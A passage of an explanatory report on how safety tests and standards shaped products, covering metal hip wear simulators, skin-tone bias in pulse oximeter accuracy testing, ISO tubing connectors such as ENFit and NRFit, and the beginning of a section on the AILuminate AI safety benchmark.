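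The new standard also came too late to influence most large metal hips. More than 500,000 Americans had received metal-on-metal hips by 2012, most between 2003 and 2010, according to *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012). By 2011 the British Orthopaedic Association was advising surgeons to consider avoiding large metal bearings in total hips.

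Medley would go further than adding a test. He wants makers to begin with ideal conditions, then add stop-start walking, poor positioning and separation, and finally test whatever is unusual about the design. For the ASR, that last step would have included testing the thin cup, which can deform when a surgeon presses it into the pelvis. He thinks standard tests should not serve as "acceptance tests" for release. He also warns that averaging can hide the few pairs that wear fastest. A pooled accuracy limit creates a similar risk for pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood.

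### The plastic that passed the same kind of test

Makers also used simulators to develop highly cross-linked polyethylene, a plastic whose molecules they bond together to resist wear. This time the low wear carried over to patients. Medical Device Network reported on a study of more than 240,000 Australian patients who had hip replacements between 1999 and 2016, about 199,000 with the cross-linked plastic and 41,000 with the ordinary kind. Within 16 years, 6.2 percent of hips with the cross-linked plastic needed revision, compared with 11.7 percent of hips with the ordinary kind.

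Lower wear probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A gap was already visible six months after surgery, before wear should have had much effect, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their surgeons or the rest of the implant. Still, a large gap that lasts 16 years is what one would hope to see from a slower-wearing plastic.

When surgeons removed some of the first cross-linked cups, the surfaces looked very different from those in the laboratory. Hard particles had probably entered the joint, a condition that makers had also left out of their simulator tests. When engineers repeated the tests with particles, the plastic still wore less than the ordinary kind. Although Medley calls the original tests a "distinct failure" of simulation, the plastic worked.

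The outcomes most likely differed because polyethylene tolerates poor conditions better than metal does. *Edge loading does not increase wear rates of ceramic-on-ceramic and metal-on-polyethylene articulations* reports simulator tests of ordinary and cross-linked polyethylene at normal and steep cup angles, in which edge loading did not increase wear. A test in the ideal position was therefore a fair guide to how the plastic would wear in a steep cup, but a poor guide for metal, whose low wear depended on lubrication that edge loading disrupts. A load on the rim still raises the stress on the plastic there and might eventually deform or crack it.

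Cross-linking improved the material of a familiar kind of cup, and the test measured the effect of material well. The ASR also changed the cup's shape, and a test with a perfectly centred ball would hardly reveal the effect of its lower rim. The test also measures how much debris a joint produces, but not how that debris affects the body. Metal wear releases cobalt and chromium, which can damage the tissue around the joint and enter the blood.

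### Approval rules and DePuy's own evidence

Comparing the two American approval routes helps separate the effect of the wear test from that of the approval rules. The resurfacing version had to go through a clinical trial and never won approval, although some surgeons used it anyway, while the ASR XL reached the market without a trial. The trial mainly revealed fractures rather than wear, so it didn't simply catch what the simulator had missed. But it tested the implant in patients, and some wear problems appeared about two years after surgery. A wider wear standard might not have stopped the ASR XL, because DePuy's case for equivalence rested on its resemblance to older hips. It could have mattered more in Europe, where approval relied more on laboratory tests.

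DePuy also had evidence beyond the standard test, some of it public before the launch. Medley found published studies from 1999 to 2004 in which stop-start motion or separation increased wear in metal hips. None of them used an ASR, and the wear in one was not considered high. Medley had advised law firms suing DePuy, so he had an interest in showing that the risk was foreseeable, but he concluded only that the studies indicated "some risk".

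The published ASR results also came from a favourable size. The five ASRs in a 2004 simulator study measured 54.5 millimetres, close to the top of the American version's range of 39 to 55. Patients with small ASRs, most of them women, were later found more likely to have high metal levels in their blood. At a conference in 2007, a DePuy engineer presented data showing markedly raised levels in 30 percent of women and 7.5 percent of men after two years. In the presentation, the raised levels were attributed to surgical technique, although surgeons who helped design the implant had done those operations.

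The most damaging allegation concerns DePuy's internal tests. George Samaras, a consultant, testified in a Los Angeles trial that the ASR had produced 16 times as much metal debris as any other DePuy product. He said it should have failed, but the company "changed the protocol instead of fixing the flaw", according to RAPS's *Bloomberg* (2013), a summary of Bloomberg's court reporting. The head of the design team testified that DePuy had dropped a redesign of the cup for financial and business reasons. If Samaras was right, DePuy's own tests had revealed the danger that the standard test missed.

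DePuy told the Australian court that it had tested the ASR extensively to the accepted standards of the time and that the design matched what scientists then knew. The parties settled for A$250 million before the judge ruled, with no admission of liability. An American settlement had already provided $2.47 billion for about 8,000 claimants.

Other makers' metal hips also did badly, which DePuy's conduct can't explain. The British Orthopaedic Association reported that 12 to 15 percent of some other devices had needed or were about to need revision at five years. These companies had relied on similar tests and approval rules, which probably let a whole class of hips through. The ASR's shallow cup and DePuy's slow response then made the ASR's case worse. There is less evidence that the test crowded out work on edge loading. DePuy wanted thinner parts to save bone, not to score well in a simulator,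 and nobody has shown that it would have studied badly placed cups more carefully without the standard.

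## Pulse oximeters and the skin tones in the test group

A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen. Before selling a new model, makers test it on healthy volunteers and combine everyone's errors into one figure. A device can pass this test even if it reads too high in people with dark skin, which may hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. Unlike crash tests that used only an average-male dummy, oximeter tests often included a few people from the group at risk, dark-skinned volunteers, but their results barely affected the combined figure.

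### How red and infrared light reveal oxygen

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, lets more red light through when it holds oxygen and more infrared light through when it doesn't. An oximeter shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940 nanometres) through the finger and measures how much of each comes out.

Each heartbeat pushes a little more arterial blood into the finger, so the light dims slightly with every pulse. Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb a fairly steady amount. The device compares the pulsing part of each signal with the steady part:

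R = (red pulse / red steady) / (infrared pulse / infrared steady)

A higher *R* means less oxygen. The maker converts *R* into a percentage with a calibration curve, which it builds by testing volunteers and measuring the oxygen in their blood directly.

Real pulse oximeters don't fully cancel out the effect of skin colour. In theory, if melanin, the skin's pigment, blocks half of the red light, it halves both the pulsing part and the steady part, and *R* stays the same. But the device's lights each emit a narrow band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the mix that reaches the blood changes slightly. Dark skin also leaves less light to measure. A calibration curve built mostly on light-skinned volunteers doesn't account for either effect.

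### Ten volunteers and one pooled figure

*Pulse Oximeters* (2013), FDA's current guidance on testing, follows the consensus standard ISO 80601-2-61. It recommends testing at least ten healthy volunteers of varying age and sex. They breathe a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen while technicians gradually reduce the oxygen, so that their saturation (the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen) falls from near 100 percent to about 70. As it falls, technicians draw blood from an artery and compare each oximeter reading with a laboratory measurement of the blood. The guidance recommends that the maker collect at least 200 such pairs.

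The accuracy score is the root mean square of the errors, or Arms. If *D* is the device's reading, *B* is the blood value and *n* is the number of pairs, then:

Arms = √(Σ(D − B)² / n)

The typical limit is 3 percentage points for finger clips and 3.5 for ear clips and sensors that use reflected light. FDA explains that for a device with an Arms of 3, about two-thirds of readings fall within 3 points of the blood value and 95 percent within 6.

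The 2013 guidance also recommends at least two "darkly pigmented" volunteers, or 15 percent of the group if that is more. It doesn't define the term or set a separate accuracy limit for these volunteers. It recommends that makers submit plots of each volunteer's errors, so an FDA reviewer could notice a pattern, but the accuracy limit applies to all volunteers' results combined.

Suppose a device has no average error in eight light-skinned volunteers and reads 3 points too high in two dark-skinned ones. The readings in both groups have a spread (standard deviation) of 1.5 points. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the square of the spread. That gives 2.25 for the first group and 9 + 2.25 = 11.25 for the second. With equal numbers of readings from each volunteer, the pooled score is:

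Arms = √((8 × 2.25 + 2 × 11.25) / 10) = √4.05 ≈ 2.0

The device passes easily, but it would score about 3.4 and fail if it were judged on the two dark-skinned volunteers alone. The next table shows how large the device's average error on these two volunteers could be before the pooled score reached 3, with everything else unchanged.

| Share of volunteers with dark skin | Average error at the limit |
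| --- | --- |
| 15% | 6.7 points |
| 20% | 5.8 points |
| 50% | 3.7 points |
| 100% | 2.6 points |

Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers therefore helps, but even a group made up entirely of them could pass with a substantial bias. Measured errors have mostly been well inside that limit. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, a meta-analysis of eight studies with 221 dark-skinned participants, reports that oximeters read 1.11 points too high on average in this group, with a spread of 1.52. That works out to an Arms of 1.88, so a limit of 3 would not catch the bias even if FDA applied it to dark-skinned people separately.

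### Early warnings and the 2020 study

The first reports of problems with pulse oximeters in people with darker skin are nearly 40 years old, according to a commentary by Lipnick and colleagues summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 1990, Jubran and Tobin studied 29 Black and 25 White patients in intensive care. According to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, they found that a reading of 92 percent reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, but that Black patients needed a reading of 95 percent.

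Laboratory evidence followed in 2005, when Bickler and colleagues found that some oximeters read too high in healthy dark-skinned volunteers. Two years later, the same group reported that the error was largest when true saturation was below 80 percent. Most patients' saturation never falls that low, which may have made the problem look less urgent than it was.

Sjoding and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2020. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of the readings. The records covered patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020 and intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The researchers looked at readings of 92 to 96 percent, which would usually reassure a doctor, and counted how often the true saturation was below 88 percent.

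| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| 178 hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

Doctors call this hidden shortage occult hypoxaemia, and in both sets of records it was almost three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. Most later hospital studies also found it more often in Black patients, but the size of the gap varied. In 151,000 pairs of readings, Burnett and colleagues found it in 2.1 percent of those from Black patients and 1.1 percent of those from White patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same kind of gap on general wards in American veterans' hospitals.

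Barker and Wilson, two executives of the oximeter maker Masimo, criticised this research in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (2022). They point out that a patient's oxygen can change a lot in ten minutes and that most of the studies combined data from different manufacturers' devices. Both objections are fair, but a delay adds error for everyone. It would create a racial gap only if Black patients' oxygen changed differently during the wait, or if staff timed their samples differently. Mixing brands makes it impossible to tell which devices were at fault, but it doesn't explain why the errors were worse for Black patients. The percentages also don't apply to everyone who uses an oximeter, because doctors tend to take arterial blood from patients they are worried about.

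Results have been more mixed in studies that followed patients forward in time. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* reports that nine of 18 such studies found no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of those nine had 400 participants in Australia and New Zealand, only one of whom had dark skin.

### Five home oximeters in intensive care

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these weaknesses. The researchers tested five inexpensive fingertip models that the National Health Service in England had given to people with COVID-19 at home. Staff in 24 intensive care units placed two of the models on a patient's hand, recorded the readings and immediately took a blood sample. The study covered 903 patients and 11,018 pairs of measurements.

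The researchers also measured skin colour with an optical instrument instead of relying on race. It gives a lightness value, *L*, and a yellowness value, *b*, which combine into the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b)

A high angle means light skin, and a negative angle means brown or dark skin. The typical angle in the study was 46 degrees for light-skinned patients and −44 degrees for dark-skinned patients.

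Depending on the model, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for the darker skin tone. Differences of this size matter near a cutoff. Under the home scheme, people were to seek medical help at a reading of 94 percent or lower. When true saturation was 92 or lower, the five models read above 94 in 7.6 to 62.2 percent of measurements at the darker skin tone, compared with 1.2 to 26.9 percent at the lighter one. False alarms were less common with darker skin.

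All the patients were on ventilators, so the exact rates may not apply to people at home. The study also did not cover the more expensive monitors that hospitals use. Still, it is the best evidence that skin tone itself affects readings, and that a modest average error can cause many missed cases.

Missed cases can also affect diagnosis. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports a study of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly falters during sleep. Scoring based on oxygen readings detected about 20 percent fewer of these breathing events in Black participants than in White ones.

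The evidence on how oximeter errors affect treatment is weaker. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) linked the errors to delays in recognising that COVID-19 patients qualified for treatment. However, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence too weak for firm conclusions about racial differences in the harm. Most studies first counted the missed cases, then separately examined outcomes for patients with undetected hypoxaemia. These patients fairly consistently did worse, but they may also have been sicker to begin with.

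### Why most makers left the error alone

Makers had little to gain from fixing the bias. In the worked example, removing it completely would improve the pooled score from 2.0 to 1.5, and both scores pass.

Hospitals weren't likely to demand a fix either, because the error is very hard to notice in use. An oximeter spares patients a needle in the artery, so staff often have no blood measurement to compare with the reading. When the FDA reviewed reports of oximeter problems for its advisers in 2022, only three mentioned African American race and three mentioned skin pigmentation. Far more contained too little information to explain the inaccurate reading.

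Ferryman and colleagues found that few makers had met the 2013 recommendation on dark-skinned volunteers, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. The recommendation was modest and, like the rest of the guidance, nonbinding.

Masimo is the maker most likely to have worked on the problem without being told to. Barker and Wilson say the company calibrates and validates its devices on nearly equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned people. They analysed tests from September 2015 to July 2021 on 39 Black and 36 White volunteers. The average error was −0.20 points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for White volunteers, and Arms was 1.42 and 1.35 respectively. The tests began five years before the 2020 study, and the share of Black volunteers was far above 15 percent, so Masimo seems to have gone beyond what FDA asked.

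Testing equal numbers of people with dark and light skin could not by itself have produced this result. If dark skin adds 3 points to every reading, a single calibration curve fitted to equal groups will read 1.5 points too high for dark skin and 1.5 points too low for light skin, which leaves the 3-point gap unchanged. To narrow the gap, the device has to reduce the effect of pigment. Barker and Wilson credit automatic adjustment of the light and five algorithms that run in parallel.

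Barker and Wilson's volunteers were healthy, and many were not very dark-skinned. The median on the skin-tone scale was 6, and the darkest volunteer was a 9. They also cite a 2017 study of infants with low oxygen, where the gap between dark- and light-skinned infants was 1.4 points for Masimo's device and 2.4 for a competitor's. So Masimo had probably reduced the bias more than others had, but had not eliminated it.

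If one company could do this under the old test, technology was probably not the main obstacle for the rest. There is no sign of crowding out. Under that test, each maker could decide whether work on accuracy in dark skin was worthwhile, and most apparently decided it wasn't.

### FDA's 2025 draft

The FDA warned the public about oximeters' limitations in February 2021 and held expert panels in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it proposed a new test in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft that would replace the 2013 guidance.

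| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of measurements | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Skin tone | Two dark-skinned volunteers or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% in each of three groups |
| Pooled Arms | Up to 3 or 3.5, depending on sensor | Below 3 for all sensors |
| Difference between skin tones, saturation 70–85% | No limit | Below 3.5 points |
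| Difference between skin tones, saturation above 85% | No limit | Below 1.5 points |

Staff would compare each volunteer's forehead with the ten shades of the Monk Skin Tone scale and sort volunteers into three groups, shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. At least half of the darkest group must also have an ITA of −50 degrees or lower, so makers can't fill it with people who barely qualify. The limits on differences apply both between the three groups and to a 100-degree change in ITA where the sensor sits. Makers have to meet every limit with statistical confidence, not just on average.

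The device in the worked example, with its constant 3-point gap, would fail above 85 percent saturation. It might pass between 70 and 85 percent, where the FDA allows a larger difference.

Even the stricter limit may be too loose. The five home oximeters had average gaps of 0.6 to 1.5 points over a 90-degree difference in ITA, so some of them might meet it, but all five missed low oxygen more often in people with darker skin. The 2022 panel had recommended a lower limit on Arms, but FDA kept the limit at 3 for finger clips.

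Under the draft, a maker whose device passes could also say so on the label, and FDA has proposed publishing a list of such devices, according to Undark (2025). Hospitals could then choose between devices based on accuracy across skin tones, which they can't easily do from a pooled score. FDA expects some models already on sale to meet the new criteria without significant changes, and intends to review their updated labels within 30 days.

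By late 2026 the guidance was still a draft. FDA had missed its 2024 target for publishing it, according to MedTech Dive. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the oximeter guidance only as "under construction", below two tiers of priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it moved up to the second tier for fiscal 2027. FDA publishes second-tier documents only if resources permit. The 2013 guidance took almost six years to go from draft to final version.

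### Objections and new devices

Industry groups object mainly to the testing burden. More than 50 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, according to RAPS. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, said FDA had raised its demands for clinical testing without enough justification. AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association also complained that the draft departs from ISO 80601-2-61, which was under revision at the time. A maker might have to run one study for FDA and another for regulators that follow the ISO standard.

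Testing fifteen times as many volunteers, each with a catheter in an artery, will certainly cost more, but two dark-skinned volunteers are too few to show whether a 1.5-point gap is real. The added cost could discourage small companies or raise the price of cheap oximeters. Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a great step forward but warn of unintended harms unless FDA refines it. The advocacy group Public Citizen was broadly favourable.

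Experts also disagree about how to measure skin tone. Martin and colleagues regard colour charts as seriously limited and prefer instruments. The FDA wants both charts and instruments, partly because skin tone can differ between a person's forehead and fingertip. It also stresses that the Monk scale is not a stand-in for race, the measure used in most of the hospital studies.

Some large makers have acted before the guidance is final. Medtronic obtained FDA clearance for Nell-EQ, a processor it says it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Philips obtained clearance for a new finger clip with an Arms of 1.6 percent across diverse skin tones, according to Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. If that figure pools all the volunteers, it doesn't rule out a bias. With a spread of 1 point, a device could read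 2.5 points too high in a quarter of the volunteers and still have an Arms of 1.6 percent.

The draft may have encouraged these products, but the 2020 study had also brought years of bad publicity, and both companies could see without the draft that customers now cared. According to Goold's *Black People Are Three Times More Likely to Experience Pulse Oximeter Errors*, makers told University of Michigan researchers that engineering solutions might already exist. Goold expects hospitals to replace the old devices slowly because they own so many of them.

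The proposed test would still not require makers to check oximeters on people with both dark skin and poor circulation. This combination matters because FDA's 2022 panel thought poor circulation explained part of the difference between patients with light and dark skin. Under the draft, makers would measure skin-tone effects in healthy adults and could check performance with a weak pulse on an electronic simulator, which doesn't account for skin tone.

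## Medical tubing connectors redesigned to a standard

The standard for medical tubing connectors came before the products, unlike stability control and automatic braking, which were on sale before any programme rated them. An international committee agreed on new shapes that keep staff from joining tubes that should never be connected, such as a feeding tube and a line into a vein, and manufacturers then began making the new connectors.

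### One connector for many kinds of tube

A hospital patient may have a drip into a vein, a feeding tube into the stomach and an epidural line, which delivers painkillers close to the spinal cord. For decades, all three used the same type of fitting, the Luer connector, a tapered cone that pushes into a matching socket, sometimes with a screw thread to hold it. *New Non-Luer Connectors*, a set of slides from about 2016 by Jaffe, a member of the ISO working groups, traces it to the 1890s, when glass syringes needed a leak-free joint with steel needles. Makers later used it for many other tubes, and even for blood pressure cuffs. Any Luer cone fits any Luer socket, so a nurse can connect liquid food to a vein by mistake.

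Food in the bloodstream can cause infection and organ failure. Some of the damage may come from fat globules that block small blood vessels, according to *Inadvertent intravenous administration of maternal breast milk in a six-week-old infant*. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, reports in *Survey results reveal tubing misconnections are common and underreported* that a 2010 literature review found 116 cases of misconnected feeding tubes, and that 21 of the patients died.

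Mistakes with spinal lines can be even deadlier. Viscusi, Hugo and colleagues (2020), in *Neuraxial and peripheral misconnection events leading to wrong-route medication errors*, collected 133 published cases from 1999 to 2019, including 26 deaths. In 19 cases, staff injected vincristine, a cancer drug meant for a vein, into the fluid around the spinal cord. Fifteen of those patients died and the other four had lasting harm. Four people died after the opposite mistake, in which bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic meant for an epidural line, went into a vein.

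### Larger, smaller and reversed

The ISO 80369 series gives each use its own connector. Part 1, published in January 2011, sets out how to assess whether connectors for different uses can be joined. Later parts fix the dimensions for particular uses, including feeding (Part 3), blood pressure cuffs (Part 5), and spinal lines and nerve blocks (Part 6). Part 7 keeps the Luer for veins and needles but tightens its dimensions. Part 20 contains the common test methods for checking whether a correctly joined pair leaks, pulls apart or unscrews.

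Manufacturers sell the feeding connector as ENFit and the spinal connector as NRFit.

| Connector | Use | Size compared with Luer | What blocks a wrong connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENFit | Feeding tubes | About 20% larger | The syringe has the socket and the patient's tube has the cone, the reverse of a Luer |
| NRFit | Spinal lines, nerve blocks | About 20% smaller | A Luer cone is too big for the NRFit socket, and a collar around the NRFit cone hits the rim of a Luer socket |

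NRFit needs the collar because a difference in size keeps a large cone out of a small socket but doesn't stop a small cone from slipping into a large one. In tests of an early NRFit design, a cone without a screw thread could still join a Luer socket under extreme conditions, though with a big leak. The committee had many possible fixes and, according to Jaffe, chose the one it could test fastest, because California had set a legal deadline for hospitals.

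The feeding design also keeps staff from attaching intravenous tubing to a container of liquid food, but NRFit protects only the end of the line nearest the patient. The other end has a plastic spike that pierces the fluid bag, and the same spike fits both epidural and intravenous bags. If a nurse attaches intravenous tubing to an epidural bag, the patient end will fit an intravenous line but not the epidural line, so the new shapes direct the drug into a vein. Jaffe thought most errors happened at the connector, but ISO had only just started work on a separate spike for spinal drugs.

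### Why makers did not change the shape separately

If only one company changed its connector, its tubes wouldn't fit any other company's syringes. Hospitals would have little reason to buy them, no matter how dangerous they thought the Luer connector was.

A small model shows how this can keep everyone on the old shape. Let *g* be a hospital's gain from a safer connector, *c* its cost if none of the equipment it relies on fits, and *p* the share of that equipment that already has the new shape. Switching pays only if:

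g > c(1 − p)

With g = 2 and c = 10, a hospital gains from switching only when *p* is above 0.8. The first hospital to switch loses 8, although every hospital would gain 2 if all switched together. Makers see no demand, so they wait too. A shared standard establishes which shape everyone should expect, and adding a deadline also establishes when the others will switch.

Britain's National Patient Safety Agency gave hospitals a deadline to replace Luer connectors on spinal devices when there was no common design to replace them with. Clinical Services Journal's *Replacements for Luer connectors are being introduced* reports that about 12 clinically untested designs then began to enter the NHS. Some hospitals received only one half of a connector and found out when a clinician couldn't finish a procedure, Jaffe reports. Patients who moved between hospitals could arrive with lines that didn't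 fit. Nobody had checked the competing designs against each other, so they might not have prevented misconnections. Other parts of the NHS waited for the ISO design, according to NHS England's *On the adoption of medical devices for use in neuraxial procedures* (2015).

Manufacturers used the same argument to ask California for more time. Their trade association, AdvaMed, warned of "a proliferation of proprietary new connectors" if the ban took effect before the spinal standard was ready. Manufacturers had an interest in delay, but the British experience supports their argument. Pharmacists and nurse anaesthetists also supported the request, and the legislature received no opposition, according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Health facilities* (2015).

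The standard also made the change cheaper. Most makers were reluctant to pay for new moulds until ISO had fixed the dimensions. Going from design to production typically took a year. FDA then waived the new 510(k) application for devices whose only change was the ISO connector.

Still, not everyone agreed. BD, a large American syringe maker, refused to make reversed feeding connectors and urged hospitals to use its proprietary design.

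### Deadlines in California and England

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1972 | First published report of liquid food entering a vein |
| 2007 | British safety agency issues an alert on epidural injections |
| 2008 | California bans interchangeable connectors from 2011; ISO working group begins |
| 2011 | ISO publishes Part 1 |
| 2016 | ISO publishes the ENFit and NRFit standards; California's feeding ban takes effect in July |
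| January 2017 | California's epidural ban takes effect |
| October 2017 | B. Braun announces NRFit products for sale in the US |
| January 2024 | NHS England gives hospitals a year to switch to NRFit |
| July 2024 | First US hospital converts to NRFit |

California's law came before the standard, and Jaffe calls the state's deadline a major driver of ISO's timetable. But ISO kept running late, and the legislature postponed the ban three times. The last postponement followed the failed NRFit test, which added a year to the work, according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2015).

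The ban had much less effect on which spinal connectors hospitals used. More than seven years after the epidural ban took effect, B. Braun (2024), which makes the connectors, announced that a hospital in Minnesota, not California, was the first in America to convert to NRFit. Hospitals could hardly have used NRFit to comply on the first day, because B. Braun (2017) announced its products ten months later and BD planned to launch its own in mid-2018. The law also never required NRFit. It prohibits epidural connectors that fit the wrong kind of line, except in emergencies, so a proprietary design could also comply. Some Californian hospitals may have used one, and others may have kept the Luer connector.

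ENFit has spread much further than NRFit in the United States, although only California set a legal deadline for it. GEDSA, the connector suppliers' association, estimated in 2024 that more than 60 percent of the country had converted to ENFit, along with about 80 percent of Australia and New Zealand and nearly all of Europe. In a survey of 261 clinicians, most of them American, 48 percent said their organisation had switched to ENFit and only 9 percent said the same of NRFit. More than half had never heard of NRFit. Clinicians who knew of it most often cited a lack of products as the obstacle to switching.

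England provides better evidence that a deadline can work. NHS England had promoted NRFit since 2017, but many hospitals still had not fully switched by January 2024. NHS England's *Transition to NRFit™ connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024) then ordered them to finish within a year and warned that the health regulator might act against those that didn't. By that October, GEDSA put the switch at more than 65 percent complete in the United Kingdom and 100 percent complete in Japan.

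On the day of the deadline, NHS England's *National Patient Safety Alert* credited the order with "significant change in product availability". NHS England was judging its own policy and gave no figures. Its 2024 alert had said that a complete range was already on sale, but the 2025 update let hospitals keep Luer connectors where no NRFit product existed or where a professional body considered it unsuitable. Suppliers had probably left gaps until they could count on orders from the whole country, as the model would predict. Hospitals in England can also switch together more easily than those in the United States, because England has a national health service with a central supply organisation.

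### Small doses and the low-dose tip

Reversing the feeding connector made small doses less accurate. An ordinary syringe has a narrow nozzle at its tip, while a standard ENFit syringe has a socket that holds some of the drug, and the cone on the feeding tube pushes into it. The cone displaces about 0.148 millilitres on average, according to a passage from the standard quoted in *Dose Accuracy*, a page by Vygon, which sells a rival system. The same standard mentions doses of 0.1 or even 0.01 millilitres for a premature baby weighing 500 grams.

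GEDSA (2020) reports that clinicians and pharmacists told it they could accept an error of 10 percent on a dose of 0.2 millilitres. That is 0.02 millilitres, and the average displacement is more than seven times as large. If all the displaced fluid entered the tube, the baby would get 74 percent too much.

According to Jaffe, several countries had already used reversed feeding connectors without known problems. But no standard required anyone to measure how accurately a feeding syringe delivered a dose, and the redesign made dosing less accurate. In the multitask model, *k* was positive here because the reversal that prevented misconnections also moved the drug into the socket.

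The committee behind the American version of the standard considered the dosing risk and still recommended ENFit for all patients, including newborns. It argued that waiting for a separate design would leave them exposed to misconnections. This was reasonable, since published cases of misconnection have been more common in infants and children than in adults. The committee left manufacturers to evaluate the dosing risk and warn users about it.

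Suppliers then developed the low-dose tip, which adds a narrow tube inside the socket so that the syringe works more like one with an ordinary nozzle. It still fits the standard ENFit cone, and syringes of 5 millilitres or less may need it. In tests Jaffe presented, ordinary reversed syringes were significantly inaccurate at 0.2 millilitres, while the low-dose tip met the 10 percent target. Suppliers had this design by 2016, when ENFit was only beginning to reach American hospitals. They developed it because their customers complained, even though no test rewarded it.

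The low-dose tip has a small moat around its inner tube, and any drug left there can enter the patient as an extra dose, so the user has to flick or wipe the tip first. After a complaint about possible overdoses, FDA found that some makers' instructions didn't explain this adequately and asked all makers to review their labels. BD (2025) objects to the greater variation in doses and the extra steps. BD has a competing design to sell, but independent laboratory comparisons of the low-dose tip with older syringes have also had mixed results.

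The new feeding connector may cause smaller problems too. It traps liquid food more easily than older designs do, so staff have to clean it carefully to prevent bacterial growth, according to *Comparison of Methods for Cleaning Enteral Feeding Tube Junctions*. Jaffe also doubted that controlled tests could settle whether home-blended food would flow through the connector, because families prepare it in so many ways.

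### Whether misconnections have become rarer

There is little direct evidence that they have. In *The lingering safety menace*, Ethington, Volpe and colleagues (2024) found 96 new cases of misconnected feeding tubes in reports from 2011 to 2023. About 4 percent of the patients died, compared with 18 percent in the 2010 review. The lower death rate may not reflect an improvement, because Ethington and colleagues searched safety databases as well as publications, which probably turned up more of the milder cases. Neither review can show how often misconnections happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported.

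Surveys don't settle the question either. In 2006, 16 percent of 182 clinicians said their organisation had experienced a feeding-tube misconnection. In the 2023–2024 survey of 261 clinicians, 47 percent reported a misconnection or a near miss. The newer survey covered every kind of tube and counted near misses, so the higher figure doesn't show that misconnections became more common. People who had seen an accident may also have been more likely to answer. The newer survey is more useful as a warning that official counts may miss many events, since 79 percent of the events either went unreported outside the organisation or had an unknown reporting status.

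Comparing hospitals before and after they switch would be more informative, but published spinal misconnections are so rare that one hospital might go years without a case under either system. A national count could work better, but NHS England did not fully search its incident records for the 2024 alert because the danger was already well known. It knew of continuing errors, including one in which a patient received a muscle relaxant through an epidural line instead of a vein.

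The best reason to expect fewer misconnections is that a Luer syringe doesn't fit an NRFit line. This helps only where staff use the new parts. Even hospitals committed to stocking ENFit syringes don't use them consistently, because the syringes aren't always at hand, according to ISMP's *Take action to prevent tubing misconnections*. The new connectors also don't stop staff from filling a syringe with the wrong drug. Tranexamic acid, which reduces bleeding, can come in vials that look like those of a spinal anaesthetic, and an anaesthetist who fills an NRFit syringe from the wrong vial can still attach it to the spinal needle. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* recommends NRFit but warns that it may not prevent this mix-up.

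## Published AI safety benchmarks and what developers do with them

An AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without waiting for its competitors, whereas makers of tubing connectors had to agree on a shape before any of them could sell a safer one. A public safety benchmark therefore changes a developer's priorities only if the score matters to someone whose opinion the developer cares about. MLCommons, an industry association with more than 125 members, hopes its benchmark, AILuminate, will work as car safety ratings did. It credits those ratings with raising the share of five-star cars in one large market from almost nothing to more than 86 percent. But laws and cheaper technology also improved those cars, and there is even less evidence that public benchmarks have changed AI models.

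### From a prompt to a grade

AILuminate Safety v1.0 tests general-purpose chat models with single questions. By mid-2026 MLCommons offered it in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi versions in development. It covers 12 hazards:

| Group | Hazards |
| --- | --- |
| Physical | Child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, sex-related crimes, suicide and self-harm, violent crimes |
| Non-physical | Defamation, hate, intellectual property, non-violent crimes, privacy |
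| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice |

Each language has about 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. The prompts imitate a malicious or vulnerable user with at most moderate knowledge. Testers send each prompt to the model and record the answer. A set of other AI models, tuned for this job, then checks whether the answer breaks the written rules for that hazard. For example, if a prompt asks which shares to buy with a pension, an answer that gives financial advice without a disclaimer breaks the rules.

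The grade depends on how often the model's answers break the rules compared with a reference. MLCommons builds the reference from the two safest small models that anyone can download. For illustration, the table sets the reference's rate of rule-breaking answers at 2 percent.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
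| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
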